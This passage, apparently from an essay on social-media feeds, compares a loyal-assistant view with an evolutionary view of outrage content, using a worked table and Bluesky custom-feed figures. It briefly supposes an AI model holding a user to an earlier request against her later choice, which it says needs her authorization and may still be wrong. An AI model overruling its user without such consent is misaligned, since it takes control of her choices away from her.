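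A user's answers may also change. She might turn autoplay off on Sunday morning and back on at midnight. A loyal assistant could hold her to the earlier request, but only if she had authorized it to overrule her, and it could still be wrong if she had changed her mind for a good reason. Loyalty removes the incentive to exploit her impulses, but the assistant would still have to decide which request to follow.

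### What other people go on posting

Even an assistant that understands its user perfectly can choose only from what others have posted. In the earlier feed of 20 outraged and 80 calm posts, users copy each outraged post three times and each calm post once. Suppose some users filter out all the outraged posts but would otherwise have copied as many of them as anyone else.

| Share of users who filter out outraged posts | Copies of each outraged post | Outraged share after one round |
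|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 43% |
| 3% | 2.91 | 42% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 27% |

About 3 percent of Bluesky users had liked a custom feed in 2024. If the same share of users installed a filter for outrage, they would no longer see it, but its supply would hardly change. The effect on supply would probably be even smaller than 3 percent, because people who filter out outrage are unlikely to have been copying much of it. They would also still live with the results of elections in which everyone else votes. This is the evolutionary account's main objection to individual control. The objection is less of a problem for the principal–agent account, because a user who escapes a bad feed has recovered what she was losing.

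Third-party feeds can affect the supply of content if creators start posting for them. One Bluesky feed promotes artists with few followers, which gives newcomers an audience that popularity ranking would deny them. Zhou and colleagues found that posts in feeds whose makers also post there had a median of about 12 interactions on average, compared with fewer than 2 in other feeds. This doesn't show that active makers cause the interest, because lively subjects may attract both active makers and more interactions. But it suggests that some feeds have become places where people post for one another. A creator who wants a large audience still has little reason to adapt to custom feeds, since few have even 1,000 likes.
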